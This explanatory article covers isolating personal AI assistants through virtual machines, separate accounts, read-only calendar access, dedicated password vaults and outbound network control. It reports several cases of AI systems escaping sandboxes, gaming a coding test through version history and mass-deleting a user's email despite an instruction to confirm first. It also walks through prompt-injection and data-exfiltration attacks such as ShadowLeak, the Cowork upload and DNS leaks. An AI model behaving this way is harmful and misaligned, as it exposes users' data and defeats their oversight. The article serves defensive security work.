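# Running AI assistants in virtual machines with their own accounts, read-only calendar access and separate password vaults

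## Why give an AI assistant its own computer and accounts?

A personal AI assistant is a language model connected to software that lets it act for someone by, for example, running commands on a computer, using a web browser or sending email. The person it works for, its owner, decides what it can access. Many owners install the assistant on the computer they use every day, which gives it access to nearly everything they can access themselves. Others give it its own machine and accounts. The full version of that arrangement, the contained setup, has four parts: a separate virtual machine, an email address and other accounts in the assistant's name, read-only access to the owner's calendar, and a password vault containing only the logins it needs.

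A virtual machine (VM) is a computer implemented in software, with its own operating-system kernel (the core program that manages memory, files and devices). A program called a hypervisor separates the VM from the physical machine it runs on. A container, the lighter alternative, is an isolated group of processes that normally shares its host's kernel.

Giving an AI assistant its own computer and accounts limits what it can affect if it makes a mistake or someone tricks it. The setup doesn't make mistakes less likely, or the assistant much harder to trick.

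### How a message becomes an action

The practice grew up among users of OpenClaw, a free, open-source assistant by the developer Peter Steinberger. United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine* dates OpenClaw's first publication to November 2025, under the name Clawdbot. Trademark pressure led to it being renamed Moltbot, briefly, and then OpenClaw. It began as a hobby, which Steinberger called a "playground project" in *OpenClaw, OpenAI and the future*. In the same piece, he announced that he was joining OpenAI and that the project would move to a foundation and stay open source.

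OpenClaw's central component is the Gateway, a program that runs continuously on the owner's machine, receives messages from chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and passes work to a language model. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* describes the sequence. If the owner asks for the cheapest train to Leeds on Friday, the Gateway combines that message with standing instructions, descriptions of the assistant's skills, background files and the conversation so far. It then sends all of this to the model, which often runs on a company's servers.

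The model can act on the owner's computer only through the Gateway. It returns either text or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and its arguments ("open this web page", "run this command"). The Gateway checks that the arguments fit the tool's expected format, runs the tool, records the result and calls the model again with that result added. This repeats until the owner receives a final reply. The check covers only format, so a correctly written command to erase a folder would pass.

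Some runs start without a message from the owner. OpenClaw's *Automations* describes a built-in scheduler that starts the assistant at set times. OpenClaw's *How automations work* explains that the jobs survive a restart because the Gateway keeps them in a database. When an owner asks for much the same job several times, the assistant offers to turn it into a routine. It restates the schedule in plain words and, if the owner agrees, creates the job and tests it with one real run. First-time setup also creates a "Proactive check" without the owner requesting it. The check runs every 30 minutes unless the model provider supplies another interval, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*. That could mean 48 runs a day, many of them while the owner is asleep or at work.

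One reason to give an assistant its own computer, apart from security, is to keep it running. OpenClaw's scheduled tasks run only while its Gateway is running, so a laptop that is closed for half the day is a poor host. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* accepts a laptop for testing but suggests a small rented server or an old desktop for permanent use.

(Much of the advice from those first months may have aged. A major update, the subject of InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026), changed installation, memory, automations and security.)

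### What the assistant inherits from its owner

Operating systems assign permissions to user accounts, so when an assistant runs under its owner's login, the commands it launches generally have the owner's permissions. They can open the owner's tax returns, read the browser's saved session files, and use services where the owner is still signed in.

OpenClaw's *Security trust model* lists what the assistant can do: execute arbitrary shell commands, read and write files, use the network, and send messages to anyone once it has access to a chat channel. By default, commands on the host machine run without an approval prompt. The maintainers defend this as a deliberate choice for a single trusted user and don't accept it as a vulnerability by itself.

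OpenClaw's *Security* explains that on a regular installation, the Gateway accepts connections only from its own machine, and most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code instead of passing the message on. These defaults restrict who can talk to the assistant, but they do much less to limit what it can do once a run has begun. An optional sandbox moves tool execution into an isolated environment, while the Gateway stays on the host. With the sandbox off, tools run directly on the owner's machine, and OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* warns that the boundary isn't perfect even with it on.

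The assistant's own files are also a risk. Jason Meller, who works at 1Password, a company that sells password managers, pointed out in *It’s incredible. It’s terrifying. It’s OpenClaw* (2026) that OpenClaw keeps its memory and configuration as plain text in predictable places. Those files can include access tokens, which are revocable digital keys to online accounts. An infostealer, a kind of malware that searches a disk for credentials, could take them all in seconds. Meller worried most that a thief would get both the tokens and a long-term memory file describing who the owner is, how they write and whom they work with, which would help the thief impersonate the owner.

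OpenClaw's older security guide supports what Meller said about the locations. It lists WhatsApp credentials, logins for model providers and full conversation transcripts under a single hidden folder, and it tells owners to restrict that folder to their own user account. This keeps out other users of the computer, but not malware that runs under the owner's account, which is the case he had in mind.

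A separate machine keeps the assistant's files apart from the owner's, though it doesn't encrypt them. An attacker who breaks into it finds the assistant's tokens and memory but, if the owner has been careful, no tax returns or personal browser sessions.

### How the setup spread in early 2026

OpenClaw became popular in late January 2026, after a post on the technology forum Hacker News. According to United Nations University, it gained 60,000 GitHub stars, which are similar to bookmarks, in 72 hours. *Agents Unleashed*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, reports millions of installations within days and heavy demand for Mac minis, Apple's small desktop computers, as hobbyists looked for separate machines to keep the assistant running. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* describes the same habit. It is unclear how many of those buyers wanted isolation and how many just wanted a computer that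 stays awake.

Meller's post, dated 27 January, contains the clearest early description of the fuller arrangement. A 1Password customer had installed OpenClaw on a main laptop, become alarmed by how much it could access, and moved it to a separate Mac mini. The customer then gave the assistant its own email address and 1Password account, much as one would for a new employee. Meller called this design "directionally correct" and described what 1Password hoped to build, a system in which the assistant requests each permission when it needs it and holds it for a limited time. He conceded that this system didn't exist yet. Meller was writing for 1Password, which sells password vaults and so has a commercial interest in advising people to get another one.

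He doesn't mention a VM or a calendar in his description. OpenClaw's older guide recommends a dedicated machine, VM or container with its own user account, browser profile and online accounts. It also warns against signing in to personal Apple or Google accounts or a personal password manager on that machine. The maintainers gave this advice to companies whose staff share one assistant, but the reasoning largely applies to a private owner too, because signing in to personal accounts on the assistant's machine removes the separation.

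Other people picked up the idea. On 2 February a 1Password customer asked on the company's forum how to set up that separate account for an idle Mac mini. A week later the same customer, red (2026), posted *Follow-up from 1Password article on Clawdbot/OpenClaw*, still looking for an answer. In *Securing OpenClaw with 1Password*, mprokopov gave the assistant a dedicated vault and a service account (a login for software rather than a person) with read access to that vault. In *My Own 1Password Account*, Jarvy, an assistant writing in the first person, describes moving to a rented server and getting a vault with read-only access. Despite the title, the vault is inside the owner's 1Password account.

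These pages are evidence that people have used this setup, but not that it works, since a hobbyist's description of a tidy password vault can't show how well the vault would withstand an attack.

Professionals also haven't settled whether an assistant should have its own identity. In *How we contain Claude across products*, engineers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ask whether an AI agent should be a separate party with its own permissions or an extension of the user that inherits the user's permissions. They expect the answer to be a mix of the two.

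### Careless owners, erring models and outside attackers

The same engineers sort the things that can go wrong into user misuse, model misbehaviour and external attack.

User misuse can be malicious or careless. Someone might tell the assistant to skip an annoying check, or to run a destructive command they don't understand. The user of a personal assistant is normally its owner, so carelessness is more likely than malice. But OpenClaw's maintainers add that everyone who can message a tool-using assistant shares its powers. For example, a flatmate who is added to the chat can use the shell.

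Model misbehaviour means harmful action that nobody asked for. Anthropic reports that Claude models have broken out of a sandbox to finish a task, and have searched a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. Its engineers don't expect better models to remove the problem. Stronger models make fewer obvious mistakes, but they are also better at finding ways around a restriction, including ones nobody thought to forbid.

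A well-known OpenClaw accident belongs in this category. In late February 2026, the assistant used by Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, began mass-deleting her email, although she had told it to confirm before acting. According to Krebs on Security (2026), she frantically ordered it to stop but couldn't halt it from her phone, and had to run to her Mac mini.

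External attackers can target the assistant through anything it reads or connects to. They may use conventional software exploits or simply send it a malicious message.

Real cases can fall into more than one category. In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it. One of its ordinary-looking steps was to collect the employee's cloud credentials and post them to an outside address, and Claude carried out the theft in 24 of 25 repetitions. The exercise combined an outside attacker, played by the researcher, with a careless user and a model that followed its instructions.

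One advantage of limiting what an assistant can reach is that the limits work whatever causes a failure. If a credential was never on the machine, it can't be stolen from there, whether the failure starts with a hasty owner, an inventive model or a criminal. Security engineers use the term "blast radius" for everything that could be read, changed, spent or destroyed if the assistant failed completely. Anthropic's engineers judge risk by how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. They say training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage keeps growing because people give assistants more access.

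The obvious alternative is supervision, where the assistant asks before each step. Anthropic tried this with Claude Code, its programming assistant, and found that users approved about 93% of the requests. The more prompts people saw, the less attention they paid to each. (Some of those approvals were surely correct, so the figure by itself doesn't measure negligence. It does suggest that a prompt is a weak barrier by the fiftieth time.)

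The older answer is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task needs. OpenClaw's older guide describes this as starting with "the smallest access that still works" and widening from there. Yue's experience shows how this differs from an instruction. The model's input included "Confirm before acting", but the model didn't follow it. If the assistant had only had permission to read her mail, the mail provider would have rejected every delete request.

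### Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta

Prompt injection is the trick that most worries security researchers. It is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, and it is called indirect when it arrives in content the assistant reads, such as a web page or an email. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term, separates it from jailbreaking, where a user gets a model to say something its maker forbids. Prompt injection harms the user, whereas jailbreaking mostly embarrasses the maker.

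The weakness arises because the Gateway combines the owner's request, the standing instructions and a stranger's email into one sequence of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that models can't reliably judge an instruction's authority by its source. His example is an email telling the assistant that its owner wants all password-reset messages forwarded to a certain address and then deleted from the inbox. If the assistant obeys, whoever controls that address can take over every account that those messages can reset.

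Letting only the owner message the assistant gives little protection against prompt injection. OpenClaw's older guide warns that web pages, attachments and pasted text can also carry hostile instructions, and says that prompt injection "is not solved". The project normally closes reports of successful prompt injection without action unless the attack also gets past an access control, because the maintainers assume that someone can manipulate the model and design the system to limit the resulting damage.

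An assistant is vulnerable to data theft by prompt injection when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out, a combination Willison calls the lethal trifecta. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft. The combination is easy to create by accident. One connector for GitHub, the code-hosting site, could read public issues that anyone can file, open private repositories, and publish their contents in a pull request.

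When Willison wrote that in June 2025, he said there was a "very good chance" a model would obey such an instruction. Models have improved a lot since. Anthropic puts the success rate of attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 on one benchmark at roughly 0.1% for a single attempt and 5–6% after a hundred adaptive attempts. But an attacker can send a hundred emails, and Willison's argument doesn't depend on high odds. He considers a filter that catches 95% of attacks a failure by the standards of web security. He was still adding to his collection, *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, in 2026.

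The trifecta describes only data theft, so it is an incomplete guide to what to contain. An injected instruction to delete a folder or buy something doesn't need a way to send stolen data out, and Yue's inbox was emptied with no attacker involved. An owner who cut off every outgoing channel would still have to consider what the assistant can destroy.

### Dana's assistant and its four boundaries

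Dana, a hypothetical freelance translator, has an assistant that runs OpenClaw in a VM on her home desktop computer, which stays on day and night. The assistant has its own mailbox, which receives messages from shops and clients, along with anything Dana forwards for it to deal with. It can read her calendar through an access token whose scope, the list of actions it permits, includes only reading. Its password vault contains three logins: a rail-booking site with a stored payment card, a grocery delivery service, and her electricity supplier's customer portal. Her own mailbox, her bank account and her main password manager are not on the VM.

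| Boundary | Asset it protects | What Dana's assistant can still reach |
|---|---|---|
| Separate VM | Files, programs and signed-in sessions on Dana's own computer | Everything inside the VM |
| Own mailbox and accounts | Dana's mail archive, her own address as a sender, and the password resets that go to it | All mail that anyone sends or forwards to the assistant |
| Read-only calendar | The entries themselves, against additions, changes and deletions | The contents of every entry it can read |
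| Separate password vault | Every login that Dana left out of the vault | Three accounts, including the stored card |

This assistant is still unsafe by Willison's test, because it can read Dana's appointments, which are private, and it can receive email from strangers and send email itself. To keep it from sending private data out, she would need outbound control, meaning rules on network destinations and requests that something other than the model enforces. Strict rules are hard to reconcile with a mailbox that can write to anyone. Her setup does reduce the amount of private data the assistant can reach. An attacker in full control of it could learn where she'll be on Thursday, read the mail she forwarded, find her home address and buy train tickets with her card, but her client archive, bank and tax records would be somewhere else.

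A VM limits what code can reach on a computer, while account permissions limit what the assistant can do online, so neither can replace the other. Yue's messages were in an online mailbox, so an assistant in even the most secure VM could have deleted them just as quickly with the same account access. Similarly, a read-only calendar token doesn't protect the tax folder if the assistant runs on the laptop where the folder is stored. The calendar provider checks the token's scope on its own servers, whether the request comes from a VM, a Mac mini or a stolen phone.

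If Dana signs the VM's browser in to her personal email to avoid forwarding messages, a mistake or break-in inside the VM could expose or damage her whole mail archive, even if the hypervisor is working correctly.

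## What does the virtual machine protect?

Dana's VM uses one large file on her desktop computer as its disk. Whenever the assistant saves something, software on the desktop records the change in that file. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for general office work, works the same way on Macs where it still runs locally. *Inside Claude Cowork*, an analysis by the security firm Pluto Security, describes a 10 GB disk image in the Mac's application data folder.

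### How far a bad command can travel

Suppose Dana asks the assistant to free up space, and it runs a command that deletes every file it can write to. The command can change the disk only through system calls, which are requests to the kernel to open, change or delete something. In a VM, these go to the guest kernel, which belongs to the VM's own operating system. The guest kernel checks what the assistant's account may do inside the VM, allows the deletion, and sends the changes to its virtual disk. Software on the host, working with the hypervisor, writes those changes into the image file.

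Dana's client archive is on the same physical drive, perhaps a few folders away from the image file, but no path inside the VM leads to it. A command that deletes everything can delete only what the guest kernel can reach. The VM might never start again, and Dana would lose the assistant's memory and any work that existed only there. (A snapshot, which is a saved copy of the VM's earlier state, would bring much of it back.)

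A malicious package is worse because its author intends harm. Assistants often install packages, which are ready-made software from public collections, and installing one can immediately run its author's code. That code could copy anything the assistant can read, and it could set itself to run whenever the VM starts. It could also exploit a flaw in the guest kernel to run as root, the administrator account with full control of the guest.

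Even then, it could reach the desktop's files only through a flaw in the hypervisor or in the software that imitates disks and network cards, or through an opening Dana had made herself.

### Six ways to keep the assistant apart

A VM is one of several ways to separate an assistant from its owner's files. These methods differ mainly in how much software the two sides share, which matters because a flaw in shared software can let code cross from one side to the other.

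| Arrangement | What it shares with the owner's computer | What an escape requires |
|---|---|---|
| Separate user account | The kernel, the hardware, and any file open to all users | A permission mistake, or a flaw that gives one account another's powers |
| Container | The kernel and the hardware | A kernel flaw or a careless setting |
| Container with gVisor | The hardware, and the kernel behind an extra layer | A flaw in gVisor, then usually another in the kernel |
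| MicroVM | The hardware, the hypervisor and a few imitation devices | A flaw in the hypervisor or those devices |
| Full VM | The hardware, the hypervisor and many more imitation devices | A flaw in the hypervisor, a device or a sharing feature |
| Separate computer | Usually just the home network and some online accounts | An attack over the network or through an account |

Hazmat, a free tool for programmers, runs the assistant under a separate user account with its own home folder and access to one project folder. Help Net Security's *Hazmat* describes a demonstration in which a contained command writes a file to the project but fails to read a private key in the owner's real home folder. Hazmat's developers checked their containment design mathematically, but the program people install is separate from that design and can have its own bugs.

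Containers hide more of the host than a separate user account does, but their system calls still go straight to the host's kernel. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* calls their strength "setup dependent". Its example of a hardened container has no external network, a read-only system disk, no administrator rights, and limits on memory and the number of processes. Many people who run containers on a Mac already have a VM, because tools such as Docker Desktop run them in a Linux VM.

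gVisor puts a layer between the container and the kernel. It intercepts system calls and handles most of them itself, so hostile code has to defeat gVisor before it can get even limited access to the real kernel. Pure computation runs at nearly full speed, but simple system calls take about twice as long, and work that constantly opens and closes files can be 10 to 200 times slower. Anthropic gives gVisor and VMs the same rating, "excellent" with correct setup, and warns that VMs aren't automatically safer.

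A microVM is a VM stripped of most of its imitation hardware, which leaves less code to attack. Firecracker, a widely used program for running microVMs, can start one in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) presents a microVM sandbox that Prasakis built for programming assistants on Macs. He argues from the architecture that the assistant's code can't reach the host's kernel, so an attacker has to break out of the program that runs the VM. He notes that Amazon relies on Firecracker to run untrusted code in its cloud. He treats containers as weaker, but leaves open how microVMs compare with the Mac's built-in sandbox, which shares the host's kernel and restricts programs by policy.

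Dana uses a full VM because her assistant needs a browser and an ordinary desktop. A separate computer, like the Mac minis that OpenClaw users bought, would eliminate the risk of a hypervisor failure.

Any of the six options would protect against the mistaken delete command, because the command contains no exploit. Even a second user account would have saved the client archive. The stronger options are worth using when the assistant might run code written to escape its isolation, which could happen if it installs packages and reads strangers' email.

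### Cowork's workspace folder

An assistant can't do much office work without access to its owner's documents. Anthropic therefore let Cowork customers choose a workspace folder to mount in the VM, which makes that host folder appear inside the guest. The VM also had access to Claude's settings folder, but passwords stayed in the host's keychain. Many Cowork customers can't judge whether a shell command is safe, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that didn't depend on customers approving each command.

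Cowork can mount a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write-no-delete. Dana could mount her glossaries read-only, because the assistant needs to consult them but not edit them. The no-delete mode would suit a folder where the assistant files finished invoices. However, if it can still overwrite files, it could destroy an invoice's contents without deleting the file.

In Cowork's first version, the agent loop (the counterpart to OpenClaw's Gateway) also ran inside the VM, and no process outside the VM could grant an exception. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether the sandbox applies to each command. A persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can lead that process to run a command without protection.

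But when the VM failed to start, nothing worked, so Anthropic moved the loop onto the host and left code execution in the VM. Now, if a local VM fails, Claude can still answer, help find the fault, and use its file and web tools, but shell commands return "workspace unavailable". Anthropic also moved local connectors, which are add-on programs that link Claude to other software, out of the VM. They were hard to audit there, and some needed databases that already ran on the host.

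Anthropic says the change had little effect on security because the VM still restricts any code the assistant runs. That fairly describes shell commands, but Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* explains that in local sessions the loop itself reads and writes files directly on the host, where the app's permission system checks these operations against the connected folders. For those operations, the customer depends on Anthropic's checking code instead of the hypervisor.

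Symbolic links, which are small files that redirect to another location, are a known problem for such checks. Say Dana connects a folder named Invoices containing a link named "old" that redirects to her tax folder. The path "Invoices/old/2024.pdf" begins in a permitted folder, so a program that checks the path as written will approve it, follow the link and open a tax document. To prevent this, the program should follow every link first and then check where the path ends.

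Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that only the mounted folders on the host were visible in the VM. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports that in July researchers at Accomplish AI showed a local session reading and writing files all over a Mac. The Mac's whole disk was shared with the VM, and only rules inside the guest kept ordinary sessions out. Anthropic's description seems to fit what was supposed to be visible to a session, but not what was actually connected to the VM. The company closed the researchers' report as "informative" and issued no direct fix.

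Most new Cowork tasks no longer run on the customer's computer. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile*, new tasks on the Pro, Max and Ultra plans have run on the company's servers since 6 October 2026, and customers on those plans can't switch back. In *A quote from Felix Rieseberg*, Willison (2026) reproduces an Anthropic employee's explanation that people disliked the local VM's effect on disk space, battery life and speed, and disliked that closing the laptop stopped the work.

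Each cloud session runs in a temporary sandbox. To reach a file on the customer's computer, the session goes through the desktop app, which must be open and gives access only to connected folders. A delete command run in the sandbox can't affect the customer's disk, but the session can still change files in the connected folders through the app, so the choice of folders matters as much as it did before.

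### Openings that owners make themselves

Dana's VM starts with no shared folders. To avoid copying files, she might share her whole Documents folder with write access. The delete command from earlier would then reach her real client archive and tax records, even though the hypervisor worked correctly. A narrower choice is to share one folder containing copies of the files for the current job.

Making a shared folder read-only stops the assistant from damaging the files, but not from disclosing what they contain. Anthropic warns against sharing the hidden folders that hold login keys and cloud credentials. It adds that even a read-only folder of program code can expose secrets, because programmers often leave passwords and keys in settings files next to the code. Dana isn't a programmer, but a translator's folders could easily include an old briefing document with a client's login details.

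The clipboard is easier to overlook. Many desktop VM programs can share it between host and guest, so text copied on one side can be pasted on the other. If Dana turns this on and copies her bank password from her main password manager, software in the VM may be able to read it. She could switch sharing off, or allow copying only from the VM to the desktop.

A socket is a connection point through which programs exchange messages, and its risk depends on what the program at the other end can do. Anthropic's hardened container has no external network and just one socket, which leads to a program on the host that can check each request before passing it on. Docker, a popular program for running containers, has a control socket that accepts commands to start new containers with any host folder attached. If an owner makes that socket available inside a sandbox, software in the sandbox can take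 more or less full control of the computer.

A virtual machine may not protect other devices on the home network. Prasakis distinguishes the boundary between a sandbox and its host from the boundary between the sandbox and every other machine. A hypervisor enforces the first, but network settings determine whether the VM can contact the router, the printer or a network drive, and common defaults allow it. Suppose Dana backs up her client archive to a network drive that accepts any device in the house without a password. The assistant could erase that backup even though it couldn't touch the original archive.

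A separate Mac mini on the same Wi-Fi would have the same problem. Dana can put a password on the drive and block the VM from reaching local addresses, or connect the VM through a network that reaches only the internet. Anthropic's cloud sandboxes can't reach private network addresses by default.

### Old tools and new additions

Anthropic's engineers reviewed what had failed across their products. The hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp (a Linux feature that blocks chosen system calls) had been dependable, but a network filter the engineers wrote themselves had failed, letting data leave through an approved destination. They say the standard tools were more dependable because well-equipped attackers have been testing them since long before AI assistants existed, while hardly anyone had tested the new filter.

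This is one company's account of its own products, but a separate flaw fits the pattern. *CVE-2026-7574 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, reports that several versions of the Cowork app started the VM without checking that the contents of its disk image were intact. They checked only that the image existed and had a version label. Malware already running under the user's account on a Mac could therefore alter the image so that its own code ran in the VM at every start.

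That attack went from the host into the guest, and a VM offers little protection in that direction. Programs on Dana's desktop that can open the image file, including any malware, may be able to read or change the assistant's files inside it.

Standard tools have flaws too. Kata Containers is an open-source project that runs containers inside lightweight VMs. NVD's *CVE-2026-24834 Detail* reported in February 2026 that in versions before 3.27.0, when used with the VM software Cloud Hypervisor, someone confined to a container could alter the guest VM's files and run code there as root. As far as is known, the host and its other VMs were safe. A possible exception is a setup with different VM software on Arm processors, where a guest might be able to write to the image file itself.

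Edera's *CVE-2026-24834* rates the flaw's severity at 9.4 out of 10 and traces it to a shortcut for speed. Kata let the guest reach part of its storage without going through the hypervisor and relied on the guest kernel to keep that part read-only, which the kernel failed to do. Edera sells a competing product and uses the flaw to promote its own design, but it agrees that the flaw did not breach the hypervisor boundary.

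Despite its high score, the flaw gives an attacker roughly the access already assumed for the malicious package, full control of the VM but no way out of it. It would matter more if the owner ran the assistant in a container inside the VM and kept something valuable, such as a second password vault, elsewhere in that VM.

In both the Kata flaw and the Cowork disk share, an important rule was enforced inside the guest, where an attacker who becomes root can get around it. Anthropic counts six main isolation mechanisms in Cowork's VM, of which two are outside the guest kernel and would still hold against such an attacker. Dana is safest assuming that the assistant can reach anything connected to the VM, even if a setting inside the VM hides it.

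AI agents got out of test sandboxes in 2026. Prasakis recounts that one of them, an OpenAI system, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Such systems are more capable attackers than most malicious packages, so hypervisors' good record against past attackers is weaker evidence that they will contain these. Dana should at least install updates for her VM software promptly.

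### What the desktop's security software can't see

Large companies run endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which monitors each computer for suspicious programs and file changes. When Anthropic offered Cowork to such companies, their security teams asked why their EDR couldn't inspect it. The VM's isolation, which confines the assistant, also prevents the EDR from monitoring what runs inside, so the whole VM appears as a single process.

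As a partial remedy, Anthropic lets administrators export event logs and read them afterwards, though it concedes this isn't the same as live monitoring. Moving to the cloud doesn't close the gap, because those sessions run entirely outside the company's computers. The gap also makes the disk-image flaw more serious. Malware that can change the image could already read much of what the user can read, but inside the VM it can also run where the Mac's security software can't inspect it.

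Dana has the same blind spot on a smaller scale. The antivirus program on her desktop can detect that the VM is running and that its image file keeps changing, but not that the assistant installed a malicious package on Tuesday night. She could install security software inside the VM to catch some ordinary malware, but an attacker with root could switch it off.

The assistant's transcripts record the commands it ran, but they are stored in the VM, where the same attacker could edit them. Dana could have her desktop collect a copy every hour and keep the older copies where the VM can't write. An attacker could still falsify later entries, but she would have a record of the package being installed if the desktop copied it before the tampering.

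## How can data still leave the machine?

An assistant can leak everything in its VM even when the hypervisor works perfectly. Dana's assistant needs the network to reach its language model, its mailbox and the shops it buys from, and the hypervisor passes that traffic along whatever it contains. A thief can therefore steal data by getting the assistant to send it over one of these connections, without breaking out of the VM.

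### A web address can carry a message

When a browser opens a page, it sends the page's full address to the site, and sites routinely log these addresses. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how attackers use this. An attacker injects text telling the assistant to open an address on the attacker's site that ends with, say, Dana's Thursday appointment. Even if the site returns an error page, the appointment is already in its log. Dana may not notice, because assistants also make such requests in the background when they load an image or preview a link.

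In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) gave a secret key to Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, and asked it to summarise web pages. When the pages contained hidden instructions, the model contacted the attacker's server in 423 of 480 runs (88%). It never did so in 120 runs with harmless pages. The test made the attack easier because the secret was in plain view of the model and its standing instructions were minimal. A current frontier model would probably obey the hidden instructions far less often. But in 95% of the successful attacks the reply to the user looked harmless, so an owner who only reads the replies would miss nearly all of them.

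In 2025, OpenAI's Deep Research, a product that browses the web and can read a connected inbox, was open to a similar attack called ShadowLeak. The Record describes an email titled "Restructuring Package – Action Items" with instructions in white text on a white background for the tool to find the employee's name and address in the inbox, then open a supposed staff directory that the attacker controlled. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw.

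Data can also leave through a request that another machine makes. When OpenClaw sends its owner a link on Telegram, the chat service fetches the page to show a preview. If injected text has led the assistant to put private data in the link, that fetch sends the data to the linked site before the owner taps the link. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* found that OpenClaw's default Telegram configuration was vulnerable to this, and gives the setting that turns previews off. Dana should use that setting, because a network rule on her desktop can't block a request that Telegram makes.

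### How outbound control works

Outbound control starts with default deny, or refusing every connection that no rule permits. The VM must also have no way around the rules. In *Tracekit Box*, Ghosh (2026) describes an open-source sandbox he built in which the VM has no network card. The VM can reach the internet only through a private channel to a proxy, a program on the host that makes connections on the VM's behalf. An attacker with full control of the VM still can't edit the proxy's rules, because they are stored on the host, which the hypervisor isolates from the VM.

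When the assistant requests a site, the proxy checks the site's name against the allowlist. If the site is listed, the proxy looks up its IP address and refuses the connection if the address belongs to the home network or the host. Otherwise, it connects to the exact address it checked. If the site isn't listed, the proxy holds the request for up to two minutes so that a person at the host can approve it.

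The proxy doesn't look up an unlisted name until someone has approved it, because the lookup can leak data too. Computers find a site's numeric address through the domain name system (DNS), and the query for a name usually reaches a server run by the domain's owner. An attacker who owns a domain can get the assistant to look up a name under that domain that begins with Dana's appointment. The attacker's server then receives the appointment, even if the assistant never opens a page. Ghosh recounts that an OpenAI research agent reached an outside chatbot through DNS lookups from a training sandbox, whose network filter didn't cover DNS.

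NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends sending all DNS lookups to designated trusted servers. Those servers would also have to refuse lookups for domain names that aren't on an approved list. Otherwise, they will forward the attacker's queries too.

It is easier for a proxy to restrict which sites the VM connects to than what the VM does on them. Most web traffic is encrypted, so the proxy can normally identify the site but not the page requested or the data uploaded. To enforce a rule about individual requests, such as "read this page but upload nothing", the proxy has to decrypt the traffic, check it and encrypt it again. The VM must be set up to accept the proxy's own security certificate. The proxy then handles any passwords and mail that pass through it, which makes it worth attacking.

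If the proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, an attacker may be able to get around it with domain fronting. The visible part of the connection names a permitted site, but the encrypted request inside is for another site on the same hosting service. Anthropic recommends a decrypting proxy to owners who need stronger protection against this.

Ghosh's system passed all 13 of its end-to-end checks, but he wrote those checks himself for a first version, and they don't replace testing by an independent attacker. He also says his proxy doesn't assess what the assistant sends to an allowed site.

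### Two thefts at Anthropic

A rule limiting where a machine can send data could have stopped the theft of an employee's cloud credentials in a February 2026 phishing exercise. The phishing email looked like an ordinary request from a colleague ("can you run this for me?") and included a prompt to paste into Claude Code. In 24 of 25 runs, Claude followed the prompt's instructions to read the file where Amazon's cloud tools keep their login keys, encode the contents and send them to an outside address.

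Anthropic explains that its safeguards in the model look for actions that conflict with what the user wants, and here the user had supplied the instructions. A human contractor with the same script would have done the same thing, its engineers say. They conclude that only limits outside the model could have helped: a network rule that refused the outside address, or a file boundary that kept the login keys out of reach. (When staff discussed the working prompt on Slack, someone pointed out that some of the company's own agents read Slack. They added a marker to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked the prompt up.)

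In the Cowork case, the files went to an address that the rules allowed. The security firm PromptArmor described the attack in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published in January 2026, two days after Cowork's release. A user connects a folder of confidential property documents and uploads a Word file disguised as a skill, a reusable set of instructions for the assistant. The file contains injected text hidden in white, 1-point type. When the user asks Cowork to analyse the folder with the skill, the hidden text tells Claude to upload the largest file it can find to Anthropic's file service at api.anthropic.com.

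The hidden text also supplied the attacker's API key, a code that identifies the customer account to use. A loan estimate therefore ended up in the attacker's Anthropic account, where the attacker could ask Claude questions about it. Cowork's network rules blocked almost every other site but allowed Anthropic's because the product can't work without it. The user didn't have to approve any of this.

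PromptArmor ran this demonstration on Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In a separate test, it got the stronger Opus 4.5 to leak customer records the same way. According to PromptArmor, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had already reported the weakness in Claude's chat product, and Anthropic had acknowledged it but not fixed it.

Anthropic's fix gives each VM its own session token. A new proxy intercepts traffic to api.anthropic.com and passes only requests that carry that token, so it rejects an upload made with the attacker's key even though the destination is the same as before. The proxy also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something from elsewhere.

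This proxy runs inside the VM because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from one sent by any other customer's program. But an attacker who gained root access in the VM might be able to bypass the proxy.

Anthropic's engineers, who used to think of the allowlist as a list of safe destinations, now call it a "capability grant", because permitting a domain permits every function anyone can reach through it. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar conclusion from the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's agents got past their network controls through flaws in a software mirror they were allowed to use. No rule about destinations alone would have prevented this.

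### Three entries on Dana's list

Suppose Dana puts her mail provider, a code host and a search engine on her allowlist.

Dana allows the mail provider's domain so that the assistant can use its own mailbox, from which it can write to anyone. She may not realise that the provider's site also accepts every other customer's login. Injected text could supply the attacker's username and password, and the assistant could then save her forwarded letters as drafts in the attacker's mailbox without sending a message. The Cowork attack used the same method with a different service. A rule that accepts only the assistant's own access token would stop this kind of attack. If the provider also offers file storage or online forms under the same domain, Dana has allowed those too.

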